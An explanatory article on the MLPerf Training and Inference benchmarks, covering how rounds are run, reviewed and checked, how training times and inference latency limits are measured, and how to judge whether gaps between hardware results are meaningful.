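# MLPerf Training and Inference benchmarks as evidence of AI hardware progress

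## What MLPerf measures and who produces the results

MLPerf is a set of standard tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. An industry consortium, MLCommons, maintains the tests and publishes the results in dated rounds. Chip makers quote the results in their marketing, buyers consult them before choosing equipment, and analysts use them to estimate how fast AI hardware is improving. Most of these readers want to know how much faster new hardware performs a fixed task.

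Training v6.1, a round of MLPerf training results published on 16 November 2026, offers about as clean a comparison between chip generations as MLPerf allows. In that round, 1,024 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 4.14 minutes, according to NVIDIA (2026). The same number of chips from the company's previous generation, the GB300, took 8.03 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.94, which NVIDIA rounds to 2. The ratio is meaningful because the model, chip count and round all match, but it compares complete systems, each with its own network and tuned software, rather than chips alone. The times cover a short, standard stretch of training, not the full training of DeepSeek-V3 from scratch.

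### Basic terms

MLPerf has separate test suites for training AI models and for inference, which means running them once they are trained. Each model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. In inference, a computer runs the finished model to answer a question, transcribe speech or make a picture.

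Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their inference speed is measured in tokens per second, while other models use other units. In the Inference v6.0 round of April 2026, NVIDIA recorded about 2.5 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in steps. On Wan 2.2, which generates video, it recorded 0.059 samples per second, or about one video every 17 seconds. Speeds on different tests can't be compared, so only ratios between speeds on the same test show how hardware differs.

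An accelerator is a chip built or used mainly for AI arithmetic. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which NVIDIA and AMD sell. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In Training v6.1, Google submitted 10 results across its Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs (Google, 2026). Large entries use clusters of servers, called nodes, that connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators through a fast network.

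A number format is the way a chip stores each number in a calculation, especially how many bits it uses: 8 in FP8, 4 in FP4. Halving the bits halves the memory each number occupies and lets suitable hardware do more operations per second, but it makes the arithmetic less precise. AMD rates its MI350 series of GPUs at up to 20 petaflops in FP4, which is 20 million billion operations a second. Lower precision can damage a model, however, and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which set out the training tests, points out that the error of a low-precision run sometimes departs from that of a full-precision run only after tens of passes through the data. A test of raw speed would miss this, so MLPerf stops the training clock when the model reaches a fixed quality, however much arithmetic that takes.

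A batch is the group of examples that a system processes before it updates the model's parameters. Bigger batches keep more accelerators busy, but beyond some size the model must process more examples to reach the same quality. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, an image classifier in the first round, needed about 64 passes through the data to reach its target with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, which raised the total computation by 30%. A large cluster can therefore finish sooner while doing more computation, which complicates comparisons between entries of different sizes.

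Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or about 6%, for any one token, according to MLCommons (2026). GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller test of the same type, uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. The full parameter count therefore overstates the arithmetic per token, although the system must still hold every parameter in memory and move tokens between the accelerators that hold the experts. This load differs from that of a "dense" model, in which every token passes through every parameter, so a chip that leads on one type may not lead on the other.

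### Origins and governance

MLPerf began in 2018. Its founders had in mind the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which industry set up to test Unix servers, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which did the same for databases. Mattson and colleagues credited such shared tests with speeding up progress in the fields they covered, and saw no equivalent for machine learning.

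Several machine-learning benchmarks existed before MLPerf, but each had limitations. DeepBench, from the Chinese company Baidu, timed individual low-level operations, so it could not show whether a faster operation made the finished model worse. Fathom and TBD ran whole models across many tasks but measured only how much data a system processed per second, not accuracy. DAWNBench, from Stanford University, came closest because it timed training up to a set accuracy, but it let entrants change the model and the training method, so a fast time could reflect a better method as easily as a better chip. Published speeds for ResNet-50 were also hard to compare, because the model had at least five variants and companies had reported results for different ones.

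The founders took the broad set of tasks from Fathom and TBD and the time-to-accuracy metric from DAWNBench, and added strict rules on what entrants could change. The first suite, v0.5, had seven tests: image classification, two kinds of object detection, two translation models, recommendation, and learning to play Go. The founders decided against a single overall score because it would require weighting the tests, and no set of weights suits every user. Entrants also skip tests, sometimes because a model does not suit their chip or the size of their cluster. Any single figure for "the MLPerf improvement" therefore depends on weights chosen by the person quoting it.

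MLCommons, the consortium that grew out of this effort, has more than 125 members and affiliates. Hardware suppliers have been involved from the start. The 2019 paper had authors from 17 companies, universities and institutes, including NVIDIA, Google, Intel, Cerebras and Stanford. Working groups of members write the reference code, rules and procedures, and a panel of experts from the field decides which tests to add or drop. Suppliers therefore help write the rules for testing their own products. The main protection is that they are competitors, so the others would have to accept any rule that favoured one of them.

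Besides the Training and Inference suites, MLCommons runs MLPerf tests for cars (Automotive), personal computers (Client), AI services (Endpoints), scientific supercomputing (HPC), phones (Mobile), data storage (Storage) and very small devices (Tiny). It also runs AlgoPerf for training algorithms and AILuminate for AI safety.

### How a round works

Each suite has two rounds a year. MLCommons supplies a reference implementation for every test, which is working code that defines the model, the data and the procedure. The speed of this code is a poor guide to a chip's performance, because its writers aim for clarity and do not try to optimise it. Entrants rewrite it for their own hardware, often over months of tuning, and then they, rather than MLCommons, measure how fast their machines run.

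Entrants must submit enough information for others to check their work. A training submission contains a description of the hardware and software, the log files of the timed runs, and all the code needed to repeat them. The logs record time stamps, the quality score at set intervals, and the settings of the run. Other submitters review the entries before publication, under a review committee. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, named Oana Balmau and Scott Wasson as the leaders of that round's review. Wasson is a director of product management at MLCommons.

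If an entry breaks a rule, the submitter is told during the review and may correct and resubmit it. The founders also allowed a practice they named hyperparameter borrowing. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the batch size. During the review, a submitter may rerun a test with a rival's settings but may not make any other change to hardware or software. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. This makes the results better evidence about hardware, because a company with few engineers does not lose merely for having tried fewer settings.

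MLCommons sometimes changes or invalidates results after they have been reviewed and published. It logs these changes on its *MLPerf Training* page, so a figure copied from a press release on the first day may no longer be valid. Each row of the results table lists the submitter, the software, the system, and the type and number of accelerators, with links to the code. Each row also has an identifier that anyone can look up. NVIDIA gives 6.1-0116 and 6.1-0030 for the two DeepSeek-V3 runs above.

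The commentary published with a round of results carries less authority than the results table. Submitters write their own statements of about 300 words, which MLCommons publishes with a note that they do not reflect its views (*MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, 2026). Companies also publish runs that no reviewer has checked. Alongside its official Training v6.1 results, NVIDIA reported faster reruns of three tests with newer software and labelled them unverified, as MLCommons requires. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to point out differences in version, division, availability category, verified status, scenario and chip count. Readers can use the same list to check MLPerf comparisons they come across.

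### Closed and open divisions

Every entry belongs to a division, which determines what a comparison can show. In the closed division, all entrants do equivalent work. For training, they must use the same data set and target quality as the reference implementation, and a mathematically identical model. They must also follow the reference for the parameters' starting values, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), the training schedule, and the way the system processes and orders the data.

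A closed training entrant may still use any accelerator in any number, rewrite the model in another software framework, carry out each operation in any equivalent way, and use a different number format if the model still reaches its target. Entrants may also change the batch size, because a system of 8 chips and one of 8,000 could not both run efficiently with the same one. They may adjust a short list of related settings with it, chiefly the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. MLCommons keeps this list short to limit the advantage of entrants who can afford thousands of trial runs.

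For inference, the closed division fixes a trained model, a data set and an accuracy target. Submitters may write their own software to run the model, but they may not retrain or replace it. MLCommons also restricts some shortcuts that don't change the model. One is speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together instead of producing tokens strictly one at a time. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that MLCommons began allowing it in two tests in September 2026, with Inference v6.1.

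The open division relaxes the equivalence requirement. Training entrants keep the data set and the quality measure but may change the model's design, the optimizer and the way they vary the training examples. Inference entrants may use a different model or retrain the given one. For example, an entrant could cut a tenth of the layers out of a language model and retrain the rest to recover its accuracy. The result would show how efficiently a system can do the task, but the speed-up would come from doing less arithmetic than closed-division entries require, not from the hardware.

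The optimizer LARS, which helps image models train with very large batches, shows what the open division is for. LARS was not part of the ResNet-50 test in v0.5, so under the equivalence rule a run with it would have belonged in the open division. MLPerf allowed it in the test in the next round, v0.6. Mattson and colleagues found that the fastest 16-chip entries sped up by an average of 1.3 times between those two rounds on unchanged hardware, and they attribute part of the gain to such rule changes. Closed results from different rounds can therefore differ because the rules changed, and speculative decoding may have the same effect on inference results from v6.1 onwards.

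Open-division entries play a small part in public discussion of MLPerf. MLCommons' announcements of Training v5.0, v5.1 and v6.0 report neither open results nor the number of open entries, and NVIDIA's Inference v6.0 figures come from the closed division. This omission matters little for estimates of hardware progress, because each open result needs an explanation of what the entrant changed, and two open results on the same test may have little in common beyond the data.

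### Availability categories

A separate label shows whether the system is available to customers. "Available" systems contain only components that customers can buy or rent in the cloud. The founders also required the software to have a version number and support for general use, to discourage code written only to win the benchmark. "Preview" systems are not yet on sale, but the submitter must be able to enter them as available in the next round. The original rules set the deadline at 60 days or the next round, whichever came later.

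The remaining category, "research, development or internal", covers experimental hardware and machines that a company keeps for its own use. The founders' research category also included clusters of ordinary commercial parts that were larger than anything a customer could order, so the label does not always indicate an unusual chip.

These labels matter most for dating progress. If an analyst plots speed against the date of each round and mixes preview with available entries, some chips appear on the timeline months before customers had them, which makes progress look earlier than it was. This problem does not arise in Training v5.0, where all 12 types of processor were in the available category.

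### The rounds from v5.0 to v6.1

MLCommons changes the tests to keep up with the models that companies actually train and run. It added Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model, because the older GPT-3 test no longer resembled current practice. In Training v5.1, the image generator FLUX.1 replaced Stable Diffusion v2. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, image generators had adopted the transformer, the design behind language models, and had grown about tenfold. MLCommons also considers cost. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B are small enough for a single node, so organisations without a large cluster can take part.

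| Round | Published | Main changes to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Added Llama 3.1 405B and an interactive scenario with tighter limits on delay |
| Training v5.0 | June 2025 | Added Llama 3.1 405B; retired GPT-3 and ResNet-50 |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | Added DeepSeek-R1, Whisper Large V3 (speech) and Llama 3.1 8B; retired GPT-J |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | Added Llama 3.1 8B and FLUX.1; retired BERT and Stable Diffusion v2 |
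| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | Added GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-VL (images and text), Wan 2.2 (video) and DLRMv3 (recommendation) |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | Added DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B; retired R-GAT (graph data) and RetinaNet (object detection) |
| Inference v6.1 | September 2026 | Added a document-search pipeline and a coding agent on small machines; allowed speculative decoding in two tests |
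| Training v6.1 | November 2026 | Added Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) and DLRMv4; retired Llama 3.1 405B and DLRM-dcnv2 |

The tests in the training suite change quickly. Llama 3.1 405B was the suite's largest model when it was added in June 2025, and it was gone by November 2026, after three rounds. Of the seven training tests in v5.0, only Llama 2 70B LoRA was still in the suite at v6.1, so it is the only test that provides an unbroken series across these four rounds. It measures the time taken to fine-tune a model, which means adapting a finished model to a narrower job. The method it uses, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The test is a poor stand-in for training a large model from scratch.

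## How a training time is measured and checked

MLPerf measures training speed by timing how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality, which takes a lot of computation. Counting how many training examples the system processes per second would take only a few minutes, but some of the easiest ways to raise that count also make the model learn less from each example.

### Why the clock runs to a target quality

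A sample is one training example, such as an image or a stretch of text. The time to train, T, depends on two numbers:

T = samples needed to reach the target ÷ samples processed per second

The number of samples needed depends on how well the model learns, which varies with the batch size and the number format. Throughput depends on the hardware and its software. If a change raises both, the real speed-up is the factor by which throughput rises divided by the factor by which the number of samples rises.

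This can be worked out for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who add tests to the suite, lists how many samples the model needed on average in reference runs for Training v5.1. The last column below is calculated from those averages.

| Batch size | Samples needed | Throughput needed to match the time at batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|
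| 16 | 161,587 | 1.00 times |
| 64 | 226,714 | 1.40 times |
| 128 | 345,907 | 2.14 times |

Suppose a system processes 100 samples per second with a batch size of 64. It finishes training in 226,714 ÷ 100 = 2,267 seconds, or 37.8 minutes. Its owner then adds accelerators and doubles the batch size to 128 to keep them busy, which doubles throughput to 200 samples per second. The model now needs 1.53 times as many samples, so training takes 345,907 ÷ 200 = 1,730 seconds, or 28.8 minutes. That is only 1.31 times as fast. If the extra accelerators had raised throughput to less than 1.53 times its original rate, the larger system would have finished later than the smaller one.

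Coarser number formats carry the same risk. In AMD's entries for Training v6.0, Llama 3.1 8B trained entirely in a 4-bit format, but the Llama 2 70B LoRA test had to switch to 8 bits partway through because the model had stopped converging properly. Mattson and colleagues note that training in some formats never reaches the accuracy of full-precision training, however long it runs. A system that relied on such a format would get no MLPerf score.

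### One submission, step by step

The Llama 3.1 8B test is small enough to follow from beginning to end. AMD led its development and also competes in it. In v6.0, AMD entered a server with eight of its MI355X GPUs. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) explains how to repeat the entry and includes part of a log.

AMD's engineers had to match a reference implementation written in NeMo, an NVIDIA software framework. MLCommons tested that code on both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. Reference implementations must use 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so that they show how the model learns when precision is not a problem. AMD replaced NeMo with its own framework, Primus, and used 4-bit arithmetic for most of the work, both of which the closed division permits.

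The training text comes from C4, a large public collection of cleaned-up web pages. The test uses the last 256 of C4's 1,024 files, in shuffled order. Each sample is a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The test measures quality on a separate, fixed set of 1,024 sequences. The model starts from random parameters, whereas many other MLPerf training tests start from a partly or fully trained model.

The target is a validation loss of 3.3. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. A loss of 3.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. A language model with this loss is weak, and the test covers only the early part of training, when quality improves fastest.

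During training, a model's quality improves steeply at first and then levels off. Scores fluctuate a good deal between runs on the steep part of the curve, while on the flat part a tiny difference in quality corresponds to a huge difference in training samples. MLCommons therefore advises test designers to set the quality target just after the bend in the curve, and to confirm that 10 to 100 runs with different random starts all reach it. The target should also be close to the best known quality for the model, although designers may lower it to keep the test affordable.

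Entrants may adjust three hyperparameters: the batch size, the learning rate, and the number of warm-up samples over which the learning rate rises to its full value. AMD used a batch size of 32.

Under the rules described by Mattson and colleagues, the clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. The measured time includes loading data and checking quality. It excludes starting up the cluster, converting the data set into another file format, and up to 20 minutes of creating and compiling the model. MLPerf excludes compilation because its data sets are much smaller than industrial ones. A few minutes of compiling hardly matter to a company that trains for weeks, but they could take up most of a five-minute benchmark run.

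In AMD's log, the clock starts 70 seconds after initialisation ends, a gap equal to 1.4% of AMD's run. In the same round, NVIDIA finished this test in 4.46 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, and 70 untimed seconds would equal 26% of that. Very short MLPerf times are therefore a poor guide to how long a user would wait for a job of that size.

AMD's measured training time was 5,178 seconds, or 86.3 minutes. In that time the model processed 184,320 samples, at an overall rate of 35.6 per second, and reached a loss of 3.291. The guide's text gives the rate as 30.7, but the log gives 35.6, which matches the number of samples divided by the time. The last quality check took just under 10 seconds.

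The system checks quality only at intervals, so run times vary in steps. In the reference runs for this batch size, the sample counts differ by multiples of 12,288, which implies 15 checks in AMD's run, nearly six minutes apart. A run that just misses 3.3 at one check must continue to the next, which adds about 7% to its time. More frequent checks would make the steps smaller but take up more of the run. MLCommons aims for checks to take about 5% of the total time, and accepted about 8% in the old GPT-3 test because less frequent checks would have lengthened unlucky runs too much.

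A score is based on several runs. AMD needed ten consecutive runs, so it could not pick the best ten from a longer series. It dropped the fastest and the slowest and averaged the other eight to get 86.84 minutes, the time listed in the MLPerf table.

### Reference convergence points

An entrant could lower T without a faster machine by reducing the number of samples needed, for example with an unauthorised change to the model or the optimizer. MLCommons prevents this with reference convergence points (RCPs), which record how many samples the reference implementation needs at each of several batch sizes. Each batch size must have at least twice as many reference runs as a submission requires, so a test that requires ten runs has at least 20 reference runs per batch size.

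A program called the RCP checker compares each submission with these records. For a batch size of 32, Arunachalam and colleagues show 20 reference runs that took between 172,032 and 196,608 samples. The checker dropped the highest and lowest runs and averaged the rest, which gave 178,859 samples. It divided that average by 1.03 to allow for chance, which set the minimum at 173,650. AMD passed because its runs averaged 185,856 samples, which is above the minimum.

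*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted on GitHub by the user psyhtest in October 2025, about a month before the test's first results came out, describes a failed check. The batch size was again 32. The reference runs available then had needed 215,040 samples on average, and the minimum for passing was 206,333. The submission averaged 180,576, about 12% below the minimum, so the checker rejected it.

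The entrant in this case had probably done nothing wrong. The reference runs had used a warm-up of about 16,000 samples, and psyhtest listed two options, which were to slow the submission down with a similarly long warm-up or to have NVIDIA supply new reference runs. The reference runs for v6.0 have a warm-up of 4,096 samples and a lower learning rate, and they need 17% fewer samples than the original ones. The rejected submission's 180,576 samples would pass today. The quality of an RCP thus depends on the settings used in its reference runs. Anyone who compares times on this test across rounds should check whether the reference runs changed, because if they did, some of the apparent speed-up may come from a model that needs less data.

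When an entry converges in slightly fewer samples than the reference, MLCommons scales its time up to match the reference's sample count. For example, a submission that averaged 176,000 samples against the v6.0 reference's 178,859 would have its time multiplied by 178,859 ÷ 176,000, or 1.016. An entry that needs more samples than the reference gets no correction and keeps its longer time. Together, the minimum and the correction remove most of the benefit of needing less data, so entrants at a given batch size have to compete mainly on throughput.

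### Run counts and run-to-run variation

Two runs on the same machine with the same settings rarely take the same time. The model's initial parameters and the order of the data are random, and rounding makes results depend slightly on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Mattson and colleagues saw considerable differences between runs of the Go-playing test even when they fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

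MLPerf set the number of runs by studying how the reference implementations behaved. Image tests needed five runs for 90% of entries from the same system to fall within 5% of each other. The other tests needed ten runs for 90% to fall within 10%. So in the first rounds, one result in ten could fall outside these ranges with no difference in hardware.

MLCommons sets no fixed limit on variation for current tests. It tells test designers to keep variation low and to choose the number of runs accordingly, and it publishes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the v5.1 reference runs, the coefficient was 3% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the batch size, and 8% to 10% for Llama 2 70B LoRA. Both tests require ten runs. Dell lists 40 runs in Training v2.0 for 3D U-Net, a medical image test with a very small data set.

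Mattson (2020) told a conference that times vary more at large batch sizes. Variation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3% at a batch size of 16 to 5% at 64 and 7% at 128, but for the older language test BERT it fell from 9% at a batch size of 256 to 3% at 16,384. Large clusters do not always give noisier results, so it is safer to look up the figure for each test.

The most compute-intensive tests require only three runs. The retired Llama 3.1 405B test needed at least 256 GPUs per submission. NVIDIA's fastest run of it in v6.0 used 8,192 GPUs for 7.07 minutes, or about 965 GPU-hours, while one of AMD's Llama 3.1 8B runs took about 12 GPU-hours. Ten runs at the larger scale would have used nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. With three runs, the score is the middle time, because the fastest and slowest are dropped.

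Three runs are acceptable only because the designers made the test unusually stable. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, they first trained a model on 32 billion tokens and planned to have every entrant start from it. The results varied too much, apparently because the model was still very early in training. They switched to Meta's finished model, which had little left to learn from C4, and gave it a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) so that it would have something to adapt to. Variation between runs fell to 3% or 4%. The designers also banned searching for hyperparameters and borrowing them on this test, because each trial run would have been so expensive.

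### Review, borrowing and corrections

Software checks an entry's logs before anyone reviews it. MLPerf's package checker runs the RCP checker and others that check the log format, settings and system description. They catch bookkeeping errors as well as rule violations. Hong, who works in research computing at the University of Florida, reported that a Llama 3.1 405B log had failed because a learning-rate setting did not match the formula for its batch size, although the training itself had gone fine.

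Entrants then review one another. The 2024 edition of MLPerf's submission rules ranks entrants by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so the companies with the most results check each other. Every entrant can see all the code and results, which are withheld from the public until publication. A typical schedule allows one week for objections, a second for resolving them and a third for fixes. Audit results are also due at the end of the first week.

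Objectors must cite specific lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee cannot agree, each submitting organisation has one vote, including the one whose entry is in dispute. The reason given in the rules is that its competitors also vote, which balances the interests. If the committee is not satisfied with the entrant's fix, it can ask the entrant to move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may also waive an error that affects performance by less than 2% and leaves the ranking unchanged.

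Submitters can borrow hyperparameters from one another until a deadline in the third week, two days before final code is due. According to Mattson and colleagues, borrowed settings worked best between systems of similar size, and they carried over even between GPUs, TPUs and CPUs.

The public learns little about entries that fail. The committee's discussions and votes are confidential, entrants may withdraw results up to the day final code is due, and MLCommons later deletes the private repository that held the submissions. The published tables therefore cannot show how often companies break the rules. The Llama 3.1 8B case above is a rare documented correction, but it involved an error in the reference runs, not in an entrant's score.

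After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a result by email, but only if correcting the fault would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four working-group chairs screen the complaint. If they accept it, they appoint an investigator without a conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report. MLPerf also marks a preview system's result invalid if the promised available entry does not appear, or is slower than the preview after allowing for noise. MLCommons records such changes in its change log.

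### How large a gap has to be

MLCommons estimates that, even after averaging, scores are uncertain by very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the rest. Two language-model scores could therefore differ by as much as 10% even if the systems were equally fast.

The variation figures allow a finer estimate, for each test, of the gap needed to tell two results apart. Averaging eight of ten runs reduces the random error to about a third of the single-run variation. Comparing two such averages combines their errors, and the usual 95% standard doubles the margin, so the gap must be about as large as the single-run variation. The median of three runs is less precise and requires a gap of nearly twice the single-run variation.

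| Test | Runs | Variation between single runs | Gap that chance alone would exceed about 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 3–7% | 3–7% |
| FLUX.1 | 10 | 3–6% | 3–6% |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 10 | 8–10% | 8–10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 3–4% | 6–7% |

These approximations assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that submissions vary about as much as the reference runs did. They also don't account for undetected rule-breaking, or for the fact that a score can remain published despite a fault that changes it by up to 5%. A sensible reader would disregard a gap below 5%, check the variation for that test if the gap is between 5% and 10%, and treat a larger gap as a real difference between two complete systems.

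AMD's own results include one meaningful difference and two that are within the noise. On Llama 3.1 8B, its MI350X took 109.76 minutes and its MI355X took 86.84, so the MI350X took 26% longer. On Llama 2 70B LoRA, the MI355X's official score is 8.27 minutes, but Arunachalam and colleagues tell anyone who repeats the test to expect about 8.5. For the MI350X, the official score is 10.25 minutes and the expected one is about 10. These last two gaps are both under 3% and go in opposite directions.

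## How an inference result is measured and checked

An inference test starts with a trained model and measures how fast a system answers requests. That speed depends on how the requests arrive and how soon they must be answered. A system can answer 20,000 questions very efficiently if it can take them in any order and nobody is waiting, but it does much worse if they arrive at random times and each person expects a reply within half a second. An inference score therefore means little without the test conditions.

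### The load generator and its scenarios

A program called the load generator, or LoadGen, creates those conditions. MLPerf supplies it, and every entrant must use it unmodified. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how a run proceeds. LoadGen first signals the system to load test samples into memory. This step is not timed, and neither is compiling the software or converting the inputs into a convenient form. Once the system reports that it is ready, LoadGen sends requests in a set pattern, records when each one leaves and when the answer returns, and checks whether the run was valid. Because the timing code is outside the submitter's code, it measures the speed of the whole system.

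The pattern of requests is called the scenario.

| Scenario | How LoadGen sends requests | Limit on delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at once | None | Samples or tokens per second |
| Server | One by one, at random moments | Set for each test | Highest rate that keeps within the limits |
| Interactive | As in server | Tighter than in server | As in server |
| Single stream | The next one as soon as the system answers the last | None | Time within which 90% of requests finish |

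The offline scenario represents jobs such as sorting a photo archive, and the server scenario represents a public website or chatbot. The single-stream scenario suits a device with one user, such as a phone that completes words as its owner types. A multistream scenario sends eight samples at a time, but MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* does not require it for any data-centre test.

In the server scenario, LoadGen spaces the requests according to a Poisson distribution, as if many people were sending them independently. Sometimes several requests arrive almost together and a queue forms. The submitter chooses the average rate. GATEOverflow, which submits results and publishes instructions for running the tests, tells users to find this rate by hand. It is usually about 80% of the offline rate but can be less than half, and a run at too high a rate breaks the limits and does not count.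 A server score is therefore the highest valid rate the submitter found, which may be lower than the hardware could sustain.

### Why the limits apply to slow requests

Two delays matter to someone using a language model. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending the request to receiving the first token of the reply. It includes time spent in the queue and the time the model takes to read the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the tokens that follow, which the model generates one at a time in a phase called decoding. A TPOT of 200 milliseconds (ms) means five tokens per second.

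Longer prompts delay the first token. In the Llama 3.1 405B test, prompts average 9,400 tokens, and MLCommons allows six seconds for the first token and 175 ms for each later one.

MLPerf applies these limits at the 99th percentile, which means that 99 of every 100 requests must meet them. An average would hide the slowest requests. If 98 of 100 requests get their first token in 0.3 seconds and the other two wait 10 seconds, the average is only 0.49 seconds. The system would meet a half-second limit on the average but miss the same limit at the 99th percentile. Slow requests also matter more when a task needs many requests in a row. If 1% of requests are slow, a task that needs 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one slow request.

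It takes a lot of requests to establish that only 1% are slow. Reddi and colleagues calculate the number as

N = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the share of requests that must meet the limit, m is the margin of error, and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With p = 0.99 and m = 0.0005, N comes to about 263,000, which the founders rounded up to 270,336. The DeepSeek-R1 test has a minimum of only 4,388. The same formula then gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, nearly eight times as wide, so a system that only just passes might really be slow on 1.4% of requests.

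### Llama 2 70B under tighter limits

MLCommons originally set the server latency limits for Llama 2 70B, a Meta chat model, at 2 seconds for the first token and 200 ms for each later one. Replies in this test average about 295 tokens, so a reply of that length at both limits would take 2 + 294 × 0.2 = 60.8 seconds.

In late 2024, MLCommons reviewed user surveys and data from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and concluded that a typical speed of 20 to 50 tokens per second was critical to a smooth experience. Inference v5.0 therefore added an interactive scenario that allows 450 ms for the first token and an average of 40 ms for each later token, or 25 tokens per second. Both limits apply to 99% of requests. A 295-token reply that just meets them now takes 12.2 seconds.

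Tighter latency limits reduce throughput because they force the system to use smaller batches. At each decoding step, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve every user in the batch. A larger batch therefore produces more tokens per read, but each step takes longer. *RoofLang* (2026) models this trade-off for several chips and language models and finds in every case that total throughput falls as the speed for each user rises. With small batches, the speed per user depends mainly on how fast memory can deliver the parameters.

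A rough formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose a step takes a fixed time a to read the parameters, plus a time b for each user in the batch. If the limit per token is L, the largest possible batch is (L − a) ÷ b, and throughput is

(1 ÷ b) × (1 − a ÷ L)

The table uses invented values of 20 ms for a and 0.6 ms for b. These values give a server rate close to the 1,469 tokens per second that Red Hat, a software company, recorded on this test in v4.1 with NVIDIA L40S GPUs.

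| Scenario | Limit per token | Largest batch | Tokens per second | Share of offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | No limit | 1,667 | 100% |
| Server | 200 ms | 300 | 1,500 | 90% |
| Interactive | 40 ms | 33 | about 830 | 50% |

This system could not meet a 15 ms limit at any batch size, because reading the parameters alone takes 20 ms. The formula leaves out the first-token limit, random arrivals and the memory each user's conversation occupies, so real losses will differ.

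NVIDIA's v6.0 results for two newer language models are the best source of published figures for all three scenarios. Both models have a limit of 80 ms per token in the server scenario and 15 ms in the interactive scenario.

| Test | Offline (tokens/s) | Server (tokens/s) | Interactive (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1,046,150 | 1,096,770 | 677,199 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,494,310 | 1,555,110 | 250,634 |

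On GPT-OSS 120B, the interactive rate is 35% below the offline rate, but the server rate is 5% above the offline rate. The higher server rate is odd because the offline scenario has no latency limits, so a system could run the same way it does in the server scenario and match that rate. NVIDIA lists seven entries as the source of its v6.0 figures without saying which entry produced which score, so the three rates may come from different systems. The server entry may also have been better tuned.

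For DeepSeek-R1, the offline and server figures both come from one entry, a cluster of 288 GPUs, and the server limits reduce its throughput by 38%. For single racks of 72 of the same GPUs, NVIDIA reports 9,821 tokens per second per GPU offline and 8,064 in server, which is only 18% lower. How much a limit reduces throughput therefore depends on the size and tuning of the system as well as the chip.

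The DeepSeek-R1 interactive score is harder to interpret because NVIDIA does not give the number of GPUs used. If the 288-GPU cluster produced it, the rate was 10% of the cluster's offline rate. If a single rack did, the rate was 35% of the rack's offline rate. Speculative decoding also helped the score. MLCommons first allowed the technique in v6.0, only for this scenario, one round before the change that Digital Matters describes. Small batches leave much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and NVIDIA used that capacity to guess up to three tokens ahead. Without the technique, the drop from server to interactive would presumably have been larger.

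The loss in throughput also varies by model. In the first inference round, Reddi and colleagues compared the server and offline rates of 11 systems. The server limits reduced throughput by 39% to 55% on a translation model, by about 20% on average on ResNet-50, and by under 10% on a smaller image classifier. One system lost at least half its throughput on every model it ran. A system's offline lead over a rival is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead in a live service.

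### Accuracy, number formats and retraining

Each test has an accuracy floor, usually 99% of the score that the reference model achieves at full precision. The ResNet-50 reference classified 76.46% of images correctly, so entrants needed at least 75.70%. Llama 2 70B is scored with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a reply overlaps with an expected answer. The reference model scores 44.43 on one version of ROUGE, so the floor is 43.99. A stricter variant of the test sets the floor at 99.9%, or 44.39. The v5.1 edition of *Benchmark Suite Results* also requires replies to average more than about 265 tokens, which is 90% of the reference length. Without that rule, a system could save work by stopping early.

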